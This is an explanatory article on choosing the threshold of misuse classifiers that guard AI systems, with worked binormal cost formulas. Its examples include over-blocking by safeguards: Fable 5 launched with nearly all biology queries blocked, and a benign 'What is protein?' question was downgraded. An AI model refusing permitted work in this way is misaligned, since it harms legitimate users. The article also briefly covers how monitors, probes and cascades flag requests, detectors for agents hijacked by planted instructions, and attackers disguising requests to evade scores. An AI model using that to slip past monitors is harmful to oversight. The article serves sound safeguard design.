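# Choosing a misuse-classifier threshold when the share of harmful requests is uncertain: the binormal optimal cut-off and its limits

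## What the threshold of a misuse classifier decides

A misuse classifier is a model that gives a request to an AI system, or a whole conversation, a single numerical score for how likely it is to seek harmful help, such as working malware or a route to a biological weapon. The operator sets a threshold, or cut-off, and the system flags anything that scores above it. Depending on the system, it can then refuse, switch to a weaker model or send the flagged content to a human reviewer.

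Setting the threshold is a separate decision from building the classifier. With a lower threshold, the same classifier catches more harmful requests but also stops more people who wanted nothing harmful. If the scores of benign and harmful requests each follow a normal distribution (the binormal model), a standard statistical formula gives the threshold with the lowest expected loss. It depends on how much worse a missed harmful request is than a false flag, and on the share of requests that are harmful, which AI companies can usually only estimate.

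### How a request gets its score

One common design is the guard model, a language model that developers fine-tune on labelled examples to judge requests. Many guard models print a word where a threshold needs a number. Llama Guard, for instance, opens its answer with either "safe" or "unsafe", and *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guard models for local languages, had to recover a score from the probability behind that first word. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a platform for such models, gives the calculation. If $z_{\text{safe}}$ and $z_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the model's raw outputs for the two words, the score is

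$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

and the platform flags the request when this reaches a threshold that the user can configure. A guard model that just prints the likelier of the two words has a threshold of one half, whether or not anybody chose it.

Developers can also skip the special training and ask a general-purpose language model whether a request is harmful. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, found that this approach outperformed the five specialised products they tested. GPT-4 caught 86.8% of plainly worded harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1.5% of benign ones. These figures date from mid-2025, and the models are now old. A prompted model normally returns only yes or no, so the operator has no threshold to adjust.

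Running a second large model on every request takes a lot of compute. A probe avoids most of that computation by reading the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers the model already computes while processing the text. The simplest kind multiplies the activations for each token (a word or piece of a word) by a set of learned weights and averages the results over the prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the probes that Google DeepMind now runs against cyber misuse.

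Probes use little enough computation to run first in a cascade. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a probe scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a fine-tuned classifier. The system then combines the two scores. In a month's trial on real traffic, the combined score crossed the final threshold for 0.05% of queries. The probe's threshold can be low because crossing it has no effect on the user beyond some extra computation.

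### What a flag sets off

Anthropic responds differently to different kinds of flag. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, it sends a request to Claude Opus 5.5 to the less capable Opus 4.8 if the cybersecurity classifier flags it, but blocks an attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead of moving to Opus 4.8. Other systems use human review. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a safety filter for Bengali, refuses a request when its unsafe score reaches 0.43 and sends it for review when the score is lower but the classifier is unsure. The same classifier has a second setting, with the refusal threshold at 0.35, for operators who want to catch more unsafe requests.

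How much harm a mistake does depends on what happens when the classifier flags a request. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that in June 2026 a journalist asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to a weaker model. That is annoying, but having a request blocked in the middle of a working day is worse.

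### Two kinds of error

A classifier's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign requests that it flags. Its miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful requests that it lets through. The detection rate is one minus the miss rate.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can be misleading as a single measure of performance. Metz (1979) showed this for medical tests in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*. If 5% of patients have a disease, a physician who ignores the evidence and always answers "no" is right 95% of the time. Metz also compared two imaginary tests on the same 1,200 patients, 200 of them ill. Test A finds 70% of the ill and raises a false alarm for 10% of the healthy; test B finds 40% and raises a false alarm for 4%. Both are right in 1,040 cases, but a doctor would not treat them as interchangeable, because A misses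 60 fewer ill patients and B raises 60 fewer false alarms.

The benign requests most likely to be flagged are hard negatives, those that resemble harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues chose to study cyber misuse partly because attackers' prompts look so much like ordinary defensive security work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) illustrates the same problem in biology with captopril, a blood pressure drug whose discovery involved isolating toxic components of snake venom. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and Anthropic deliberately accepted the false positives as a "safety margin". In August 2026, an update that rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Changing the classifier in this way can reduce false flags without letting more harm through, whereas moving the threshold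 of an unchanged classifier reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

### What rarity does to a good classifier

Suppose a million requests arrive and 100 of them are harmful. The share of harmful requests, called the prevalence or base rate and written π, is 1 in 10,000. A classifier with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 90 of the harmful requests. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 benign ones, about 10,000, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged requests is harmful.

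That last quantity, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, is the precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{detection rate}}{\pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}}$$

The detection rate and the FPR each describe one group of requests taken alone, so they stay put when the mix of the two groups changes. Precision does not. For the same classifier, in a million requests:

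| Prevalence | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 8% | 72,000 | 9,200 | 88.7% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The top row is typical of a test set built with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. The 8% row uses the prevalence that *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, treats as realistic. How flags should be interpreted depends heavily on whether real traffic is closer to that row or to the bottom one.

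Lowering the FPR to 0.05% raises precision to 15%, because the million requests then produce about 500 false flags alongside the 90 true ones. Cunningham and colleagues also report 0.05% for Anthropic's cascade, but their figure is the share of all queries flagged, including harmful ones. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, a system that flagged 500 requests in a million could have at most 100 true flags among them, so its precision could not exceed 20%.

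People tend to ignore prevalence when they judge a positive result, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this point to computer security. When the thing sought is rare, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate (FPR). Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 show an attack. A detector that caught all of these records would need an FPR of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of them at the same FPR, that share would fall to 58%. If it caught them all but its FPR rose to 1 in 1,000, the share would fall to about 2%.

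Axelsson expected that a security officer facing such a stream of false alarms would soon learn to ignore it. He had no experiments from computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. The same concern applies to any misuse classifier whose flags go to human reviewers. It applies less to an automatic fallback, which works the same way however many false flags came before, though there the false flags harm users.

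The same arithmetic applies to recent detectors. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested systems meant to detect when an attacker has taken over an AI agent by planting instructions in material it reads. With 2% of sessions under attack, one detector that looked respectable on standard measures had a precision of 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the share of hard negatives among the benign sessions moved that precision between 0.039 and 0.117. The FPR therefore depends partly on the traffic, and a rate measured on easy benign requests will be too low for harder traffic. In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none varied that share.

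### Why the ROC curve does not pick a threshold

The usual way to describe a classifier without committing to a threshold is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The curve comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the early 1950s to evaluate radar operators. It came into use in medicine in the 1960s, and Charles Metz of the University of Chicago wrote an introduction for doctors, *Basic principles of ROC analysis*, in 1978.

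People often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An area of 1 is perfect, and one half is no better than chance. The detector with a precision of 0.076 had an area of 0.879. Neither axis involves prevalence, so the curve is the same whether half of all requests are harmful or one in a million. The curve is therefore useful for comparing classifiers, but it isn't enough by itself to choose a threshold.

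The area under the curve also averages over false positive rates that no operator would tolerate. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, considered the ordinary area unreliable at the low rates that matter in production. They measured the curve on a logarithmic scale between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%.

*ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative Belief Ratio* (Al-Labadi, Evans and Liang, 2022) gives an example in which a classifier has a very high area under the ROC curve, but the rule that minimizes total errors is useless. In terms of requests, let F(c) be the share of benign requests that score at or below c, and suppose that the corresponding share of harmful requests is F(c)^99. The area under the curve is then 0.99. At a prevalence of 2.5%, the threshold with the fewest total errors flags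 just under 1% of benign requests and misses 39% of harmful ones. At a prevalence of 1%, never flagging anything gives the fewest errors.

A harmful request is $99\,F(c)^{98}$ times as likely as a benign one to receive a score of $c$, and this ratio can never exceed 99. At 1% prevalence, benign requests outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, so no score makes a request more likely than not to be harmful. Flagging requests therefore cannot reduce the expected number of errors.

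Few people would accept that rule for requests about biological weapons, and the example depends on treating a miss and a false flag as equally bad. If one miss counts as much as 100 false flags and prevalence is still 1%, the same classifier at its best threshold flags about 4.6% of benign requests and misses about 1% of harmful ones.

The best cut-off depends on prevalence even when the errors are weighted. *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* (National Academies) gives an example in which a missed disease shortens life by half a year and a false alarm by a twentieth of a year. When 10% of the population has the disease, the test detects 80% of cases at the best cut-off, with an FPR of 17%. When 1% has it, the same test detects 42% of cases at the best cut-off, with an FPR of 1%.

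### The inputs to the choice

A threshold therefore needs an error weight (how many false flags count as much as one miss), a prevalence, and the distributions of benign and of harmful scores. Take an invented classifier whose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and whose harmful scores follow one with mean 4 and the same spread. The area under its ROC curve is 0.998. Let the error weight be 100 and the prevalence 1 in 10,000. In a million requests, three possible cut-offs do the following, with the total cost in units of one false flag:

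| Cut-off | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | Benign requests flagged | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 22,700 | 0.4% | 23,000 |
| 3 | 84 | 1,350 | 5.9% | 2,900 |
| 4 | 50 | 32 | 61% | 5,000 |

The middle cut-off gives the lowest loss of the three, although about 94% of the requests it flags are harmless. An operator who wanted reasonable precision would choose a cut-off of 4 and miss half the harmful requests.

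The calculated cut-off can be wrong if the assumed scores, prevalence or error weight are wrong. If attackers learn to disguise their requests and lower the mean harmful score to 3, a cut-off of 3 misses 50 harmful requests instead of the expected 16, and the weighted error total more than doubles. If only 10 requests in the million are harmful, the total is about 1,500 at a cut-off of 3 and 530 at a cut-off of 4, so 4 becomes the better choice. Keeping the 100 harmful requests and lowering the error weight from 100 to 10 gives practically the same two totals, because a tenfold error in either the prevalence or the weight affects the comparison in the same way.

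## Computing the binormal optimal cut-off

A cut-off of 3 had the lowest cost of the three tried so far on the invented classifier. When benign and harmful scores both follow normal distributions, a short calculation gives the best cut-off, which here is 3.15. The calculation also shows how much the best cut-off changes when an input changes, and when the operator would do better to flag nothing.

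### The cost of a cut-off

Let k be the error weight and π the prevalence. In units of one false flag, the expected cost per request at cut-off c is

$$R(c) = k\pi\,\text{FNR}(c) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}(c)$$

The first term is k times the chance that a request is harmful and gets through. The second is the chance that a request is benign and gets flagged. *Bayesian Receiver Operating Characteristic Estimation of Multiple Tests*, which compares tuberculosis tests in cattle from Chad, uses this expression as one of two ways to choose a cut-off.

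This version leaves out the cost of correct decisions. Metz, Starr and Lusted (1976), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine*, gave each of the four possible outcomes a cost and added a fixed overhead for doing the test at all. Their formula leads to the same best cut-off as R(c) if

$$k = \frac{C_{\text{miss}} - C_{\text{catch}}}{C_{\text{false flag}} - C_{\text{correct pass}}}$$

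The error weight k therefore compares two differences. If a reviewer has to spend an hour on every harmful request the system catches, the benefit of catching one rather than missing it shrinks, and k is a little smaller.

The formula also assumes that the harms from separate errors add up. Metz and colleagues pointed out that this assumption fails for the risk of death, since "a person can die but once", though the error is small when the risks are small. Similarly, if one attacker sends ten requests about the same weapon, missing all ten may do little more harm than missing only the one that mattered.

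### Where the cost is lowest

Let $f_0(c)$ and $f_1(c)$ be the heights of the benign and harmful score distributions at c. Raising the cut-off slightly lets through the harmful requests that score just above it, which adds cost in proportion to $k\pi f_1(c)$. It also spares the benign requests that score there, which saves cost in proportion to $(1-\pi)f_0(c)$. The derivative is the difference:

$$R'(c) = k\pi f_1(c) - (1-\pi) f_0(c)$$

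It is zero when

$$\frac{f_1(c)}{f_0(c)} = \frac{1-\pi}{k\pi} = \beta$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely a score is among harmful requests than among benign ones. The right side, β, is the critical likelihood ratio. In the running example, with k = 100 and π = 1 in 10,000, β is 0.9999/0.01, or 99.99, so flagging a request is worthwhile only if its score is at least about 100 times more likely among harmful requests.

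A zero derivative doesn't prove that a cut-off is the best one, but comparing the losses from flagging and not flagging at each score s identifies the best rule. Flagging the requests that score s avoids a loss of $k\pi f_1(s)$ from misses and adds a loss of $(1-\pi)f_0(s)$ from false flags. The first amount is larger exactly when the likelihood ratio exceeds β. Choosing the smaller loss at every score minimizes the total, so the best rule is to flag wherever the likelihood ratio exceeds β. This argument doesn't require normal distributions. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* adds that, among all rules with a given false positive rate, a rule based on the likelihood ratio has the highest detection rate.

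The rule is simpler in terms of probabilities. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a request is harmful, given its score, are the likelihood ratio times π/(1−π). When the likelihood ratio equals β, those odds are 1 to k. The operator should therefore flag any request whose probability of being harmful is above 1/(k+1), which is about 1% when k is 100. A threshold of one half would be right only if a miss were no worse than a false flag. If a guard model's score were the probability of harm in the traffic it receives, the operator could set the threshold at 0.0099. But the score depends on the mix of examples in the training data, where harmful requests are usually far more common than in real traffic.

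### The slope of the ROC curve

The same condition has a geometric form. When the cut-off rises a little, the detection rate falls in proportion to $f_1(c)$ and the false positive rate falls in proportion to $f_0(c)$. The slope of the ROC curve is the first change divided by the second, so it equals the likelihood ratio at that cut-off. At the best cut-off, then, the slope of the curve is β. Metz and colleagues derived the condition in this form:

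$$\frac{d\,\text{TPR}}{d\,\text{FPR}} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_{\text{false flag}} - C_{\text{correct pass}}}{C_{\text{miss}} - C_{\text{catch}}}$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the detection rate. An ROC curve normally starts out steep at the lower left and flattens towards the upper right. Rare harm or costly false flags therefore push the best operating point towards the lower left, where both rates are low. In the National Academies screening example, the drop in prevalence from 10% to 1% raised the required slope from 0.90 to 9.9, which is why the best detection rate fell so far.

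The running example needs a slope of 100. At that point on the curve, raising the detection rate by one percentage point raises the false positive rate by 0.01 of a percentage point. In a million requests, that means one more harmful request caught and 100 more false flags, which is the ratio that k sets.

### The formula for equal spreads

Suppose that benign scores have mean $\mu_0$, harmful scores have a higher mean $\mu_1$, and both have standard deviation σ. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

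$$\ln\frac{f_1(c)}{f_0(c)} = \frac{(c-\mu_0)^2 - (c-\mu_1)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2}\left(c - \frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}\right)$$

The squared terms in c cancel and leave a straight line. Setting this equal to ln β and solving gives

$$c^* = \frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu_1-\mu_0}\,\ln\beta$$

The cut-off starts at the midpoint between the two means, where a score is equally likely in either group, and moves up as β grows. With means of 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the midpoint is 2. Each further unit of score multiplies the likelihood ratio by $e^4$, about 55, so reaching a ratio of 100 takes another 1.15 units:

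$$c^* = 2 + \frac{\ln 99.99}{4} = 2 + 1.15 = 3.15$$

In 1996, Halpern, Albert and colleagues, in *Comparison of Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*, gave the two rates at the optimum directly. Let d be the separation, $(\mu_1-\mu_0)/\sigma$, and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Then

$$\text{FPR} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{2} - \frac{\ln\beta}{d}\right), \qquad \text{detection rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2} - \frac{\ln\beta}{d}\right)$$

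In the running example, the false-positive rate is 0.081% and the detection rate is 80%. In a million requests, the classifier catches 80 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags about 810 benign ones, so its precision is 9%. The total cost is about 2,790 units, compared with 2,940 at a cut-off of 3 and 10,000 with no flagging.

A precision of 9% is an average over all flagged requests. Requests that score just above 3.15 have only a 1% chance of being harmful, but those with higher scores are much more likely to be harmful, which raises the average.

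Small errors in the cut-off raise the total cost only slightly. Moving the cut-off by 0.2 in either direction adds between 7% and 10%, bringing the total to about 3,060 at 2.95 and about 2,980 at 3.35.

### How the error weight and the prevalence move it

Since ln β = ln((1−π)/π) − ln k, the two inputs contribute separately to the cut-off. In the running example, the rarity of harm raises the cut-off by 2.30 from the midpoint, and the error weight lowers it by 1.15. A tenfold change in either input moves the cut-off by ln(10)/d, which is 0.58.

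| Error weight | Prevalence | Best cut-off | Detection rate | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.58 | 92% | 0.50% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.58 | 92% | 0.50% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.15 | 80% | 0.081% | 9.0% |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 3.73 | 61% | 0.0097% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.73 | 61% | 0.0097% | 39% |

The error weight k and the prevalence π enter the formula only through kπ/(1−π), which is approximately kπ when harm is rare, so a tenfold error in either has about the same effect. Measuring one to within a few per cent therefore helps little while the other is uncertain by a factor of ten. Rows that share a cut-off differ only in precision.

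The formula can also be used to work out which assumptions would make a given cut-off optimal. Someone who set the cut-off at 4 to get reasonable precision would flag only requests with likelihood ratios above $e^8$, about 3,000. That is the best choice if a miss counts as much as 3.4 false flags, or if only about 1 request in 300,000 is harmful. We can't tell from the cut-off alone which of these the operator believed.

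Software defaults can hide this step. *ThresholdROC* (Perez-Jaume, Skaltsa and colleagues, 2017) describes an R package that takes a prevalence as input, but the package's default costs are set to cancel that prevalence exactly. With those defaults β is always 1, so the cut-off maximises Youden's index (the detection rate minus the false positive rate). If the spreads are equal, this cut-off is the midpoint between the two means. In the running example the midpoint is 2, and the total cost there is more than twice that of flagging nothing.

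The right error weight also depends on the classifier's place in a larger system. Metz and colleagues observed that a screening test and a follow-up test need different thresholds when used together than when used alone. Suppose that a flag from a first-stage probe only sends the exchange to a second classifier, and that doing this to a benign exchange is a thousandth as bad as wrongly flagging a user. The error weight for the probe is then 100,000 and its best cut-off drops to 1.42. At that setting it passes on 99.5% of harmful requests and 7.7% of benign ones. This cut-off assumes that the second classifier catches every harmful request it receives. If it misses some, passing on a harmful request does less good, and the probe's cut-off should be somewhat higher.

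### How the separation moves it

The separation has little effect on the cut-off but a large effect on what the cut-off achieves. With k = 100 and π = 1 in 10,000:

| Separation | Area under ROC curve | Best cut-off | Detection rate | FPR | Total cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.921 | 3.30 | 10% | 0.048% | 9,500 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 3.04 | 49% | 0.120% | 6,300 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 3.15 | 80% | 0.081% | 2,800 |
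| 5 | 0.9998 | 3.42 | 94% | 0.031% | 880 |

With a separation of 2, the best cut-off misses 90% of harmful requests, even though the area under the curve looks respectable. Lowering the cut-off would add false flags that outweigh the extra catches. The classifier saves only about 5% of the cost of having none, which equals the cost of about 500 false flags per million requests. The overhead in Metz and colleagues' formula doesn't affect the cut-off, but here a little extra computing time or delay could make the classifier not worth running.

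The formula gives a simple test of whether a classifier is good enough for the job. The best cut-off lies below the harmful mean, so that more than half of harmful requests are caught, only if

$$d > \sqrt{2\ln\beta}$$

For β = 100 the separation must exceed 3.03, and for β = 1,000 it must exceed 3.72. Tables in *Finding the Optimal Threshold of a Parametric ROC Curve* (Hwang, Hung and colleagues, 2018) show the same pattern at a milder β of 9, which weights the benign group's rate nine times as heavily as the detection rate. With means 0.5 apart, the best cut-off was 4.64 and the detection rate was zero to four decimal places. The detection rate was 46% with means 2 apart and 64% with means 2.5 apart. This fits the condition, under which the detection rate reaches 50% at a separation of 2.10.

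Halpern and colleagues treated ROC slopes between 0.1 and 3.0 as the relevant range for radiology, and thought a diagnostic test was probably of no use outside it. The areas under the curves they studied ran from 0.68 to 0.99, and their limit is sensible for most tests of that quality. The running example's slope of 100 is far outside the range, and is workable only because the invented classifier separates the two groups unusually well.

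The means and spreads are estimates, so the cut-off computed from them is too. Perez-Jaume and colleagues drew 100 scores from each of two normal distributions with means 0 and 2 and used a β of 1. They estimated a cut-off of 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.08, when the true value was 1. For the running example, also with 100 scores from each group, the same approximation gives an interval of about 0.28 on either side, twice as wide. Any error in the estimated variance is multiplied by ln β/(μ₁−μ₀), so it affects the cut-off when β is 100 but not when β is 1.

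### The formula for unequal spreads

Harmful and benign scores can vary by different amounts. In the six ROC curves that Halpern and colleagues fitted to radiology data, the standard deviation for normal cases was between 0.44 and 1.29 times that for abnormal cases, and it was smaller in five of the six.

Let the standard deviations be $\sigma_0$ for benign scores and $\sigma_1$ for harmful ones. Setting the logarithm of the likelihood ratio equal to ln β now gives

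$$\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1} + \frac{(c-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{(c-\mu_1)^2}{2\sigma_1^2} = \ln\beta$$

Multiplying by $2\sigma_0^2\sigma_1^2$ and collecting the powers of c turns this into a quadratic equation:

$$(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_0^2)\,c^2 - 2(\sigma_1^2\mu_0-\sigma_0^2\mu_1)\,c + \sigma_1^2\mu_0^2-\sigma_0^2\mu_1^2 - 2\sigma_0^2\sigma_1^2\ln\frac{\beta\sigma_1}{\sigma_0} = 0$$

The quadratic formula gives two solutions. The cost has a minimum where the likelihood ratio rises through β as the score increases, because flagging starts to pay there. That is always the solution with the plus sign:

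$$c^* = \frac{\sigma_1^2\mu_0 - \sigma_0^2\mu_1 + \sigma_0\sigma_1\sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2 + 2(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_0^2)\ln(\beta\sigma_1/\sigma_0)}}{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_0^2}$$

Anyone copying this formula from the literature has reason to check the expression under the root. The 2021 preprint of *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence* (Al Labadi, Evans and Liang) omits the squared difference between the means, which the version published in 2022 includes. If harmful scores in the running example have a standard deviation of 1.5, the correct formula gives a cut-off of 3.21. Without that term, the formula gives 1.05, and the classifier would flag 15% of benign requests instead of 0.07%.

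When harm is rare, the best cut-off depends much more on the benign standard deviation than on the harmful one. In the running example, raising the benign standard deviation by 10% moves the cut-off from 3.15 to 3.37, while raising the harmful one by 10% moves it only to 3.16. The cut-off is more than three standard deviations above the benign mean, so a slightly wider benign distribution puts many more benign requests above it. Widening the harmful distribution has less effect because the cut-off is within one standard deviation of the harmful mean.

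Larger differences make the point more sharply:

| Benign spread | Harmful spread | Best cut-off | Detection rate | FPR | Cost per million at best cut-off | Cost per million at 3.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.15 | 80% | 0.081% | 2,790 | 2,790 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.21 | 70% | 0.067% | 3,660 | 3,670 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 4.39 | 35% | 0.173% | 8,230 | 19,800 |

An operator who wrongly assumed equal spreads would lose almost nothing in the second row, but in the third row would incur about twice the loss of flagging nothing. Benign requests are plentiful, so their spread is easier to measure than that of harmful requests.

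### The second crossing

The other solution of the quadratic is a second cut-off. When harmful scores are more spread out than benign ones, both very high and very low scores are typical of harmful requests in the model, because the narrower benign distribution produces almost no extreme scores in either direction. The likelihood ratio exceeds β above the upper cut-off and below the lower one, so strictly the best rule is to flag scores in both ranges.

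With a harmful standard deviation of 1.5, the lower crossing is at −9.6, where there is practically no traffic. Even with a standard deviation of 3, it is at −4.4. In about four million requests, flagging below that point would catch one more harmful request and add about 23 false flags. An operator can safely ignore the lower crossing and use only the upper one.

If β is small and the harmful distribution is wide, the likelihood ratio can exceed β at every score, and the best policy is then to flag everything. Halpern and colleagues found this in their analysis of gallium scans for hidden infection, where at a slope of 0.1 the best policy for both hospitals was to call every patient positive. The same would happen with a misuse classifier only if harmful requests were very common or the error weight were enormous.

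When benign scores are more spread out than harmful ones, the pattern reverses. The likelihood ratio rises with the score, peaks and then falls, because the wide benign distribution eventually dominates at the top of the scale too. Flagging is worthwhile only between the two crossings, which are at 4.39 and 10.0 in the third row of the table. Few operators would want to allow a request because its score was too high, and in this case flagging scores above 10.0 as well makes no practical difference.

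Metz noted that the slope of an ROC curve must fall steadily from left to right if the decision-maker uses the evidence properly. A binormal curve with unequal spreads breaks this rule somewhere, because a higher score does not always mean a higher likelihood ratio. This usually happens in a remote tail, where there are few data to check the normal model, so a second crossing there is poor evidence about real requests.

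### When no finite cut-off is best

With a wide benign distribution, the likelihood ratio has a highest value:

$$\text{LR}_{\max} = \frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}{2(\sigma_0^2-\sigma_1^2)}\right)$$

If β is above the maximum likelihood ratio, never flagging gives the lowest cost, as in the earlier example, where the likelihood ratio could not exceed 99. The expression under the square root in the formula for c* is then negative, so there is no real solution, and the cost keeps falling as the cut-off rises.

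Al-Labadi and colleagues give an example with a benign mean of 1, a harmful mean of 2, a benign standard deviation of 1.5 and a harmful one of 1, with both errors weighted equally. The highest likelihood ratio is $1.5\,e^{0.4}$, or 2.24. With k = 1, β is (1−π)/π, which exceeds 2.24 when the prevalence is below 0.309. The cost then has no minimum at a finite cut-off.

They state the condition as if it worked in both directions, so that a finite best cut-off exists whenever the expression under the root is zero or positive. In fact, the condition is necessary but not sufficient. The proof in their preprint checks the second derivative, which shows only that the cost is lower at the solution than at cut-offs close by. At a prevalence of 0.31, the formula gives a cut-off of 2.66. The classifier there misses 74.6% of the harmful group and flags 13.4% of the benign one, for an error rate of

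$$0.31 \times 0.746 + 0.69 \times 0.134 = 0.324$$

The error rate dips slightly at a cut-off of 2.66, rises to a low peak at 2.94, and then falls towards 0.31, the error rate of never flagging, as the cut-off goes to infinity. The likelihood-ratio rule still holds, since flagging only the scores between 2.66 and 2.94 gives an error rate of 0.3099. A single cut-off cannot follow that rule because it also flags every score above 2.94.

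A reliable check is to compare the cost at c* with the cost of never flagging, which is kπ. The cut-off is better only if

$$\frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{FPR}} > \beta$$

Here the detection rate covers all harmful requests above the cut-off, so the test applies to everything the operator would flag, not just the requests at the margin. In this example, the ratio is at most 1.99 at any cut-off, so a single cut-off beats never flagging only when the prevalence is above about 0.335. For prevalences between 0.309 and 0.335, the formula returns a cut-off that the operator should not use. This can't happen with equal spreads, because the ratio then grows without limit as the cut-off rises.

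Perez-Jaume and colleagues recommend a different check, plotting the cost and calculating its second derivative at the chosen cut-off. A value near zero means that the minimum lies on a plateau, and they advise the user to reconsider the costs. At a prevalence of 0.31, the problem would be visible in the plot. The second derivative needs more careful interpretation when harm is rare, because it can be near zero even at a sound minimum. It is 0.011 in the running example, where the minimum is sound, and 0.008 at a prevalence of 0.31. The two cases look different only when the second derivative is divided by the cost, which gives 4 in the running example and 0.02 in the other.

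The problem also occurs with real data, as when Al-Labadi and colleagues tried to use age to predict which Covid-19 patients would die. Among 646 men, the 52 who died had a mean age of 68 (standard deviation 14), and the survivors had a mean age of 49 (standard deviation 18). The area under the ROC curve was about 0.81. With equally weighted errors β is 11.4, but the likelihood ratio for normal curves with these means and standard deviations never exceeds 5.9, so the equation has no solution. It has none for the women either. The ages were clearly not normally distributed, so the exact figures mean little, but a method that doesn't assume normality also put the men's cut-off at 85.5, above the age of every survivor. If a missed death counts at least twice as much as a false alarm, the equation for the men has a solution again, although that cut-off would still have to perform better than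 flagging no one.

Even with a high error weight, the binormal equation can fail to give a useful cut-off for a misuse classifier. If the benign standard deviation in the running example doubles to 2 and the error weight stays at 100, the area under the ROC curve is still 0.96. But the highest likelihood ratio is now 29, and flagging a request reduces expected loss only when the ratio is above 100, so the best policy is to let every request through. Raising the error weight to 350 would give the equation a solution, but using that single cut-off would lead to a higher expected loss than flagging nothing.

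## Setting the error weight

An operator can't estimate the error weight k from classifier scores, because k depends on what people do with harmful answers and on how a wrong flag affects someone who meant no harm. The operator can estimate these effects separately and combine them into k. They can also calculate the k implied by a threshold rule already in use and judge whether it is believable.

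### The harm that a miss adds

Most harmful requests that get through probably lead to nothing. The expected harm from a miss is a product of four factors, and dividing it by the cost of a false flag, C, gives the weight:

$$k = \frac{a \times u \times D \times (1-s)}{C}$$

Here a is the chance that the person acts on the answer, u is how much the answer raises the chance of success, D is the damage a success does, and s is the chance that a later safeguard stops the attempt. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 acts on the answer, the answer raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points, a success does $100 million of damage, and later safeguards stop half of all attempts. A miss then costs $1,000 on average. If a false flag costs $10, k is 100, as in the running example.

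The factor u measures help beyond what the person could get elsewhere, so answering a malicious request for textbook chemistry may add almost no harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk from the yearly number of attempts, the damage per success, and the chance of success given the time an attacker invests, then subtracts the risk that would exist without an AI assistant. Safeguards in this model work by taking up the attacker's time, so a flag may only delay an attempt. The paper describes it as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

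Laboratory results don't translate directly into a value for u either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which language models made novices five times better at laboratory work. They associated that result with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

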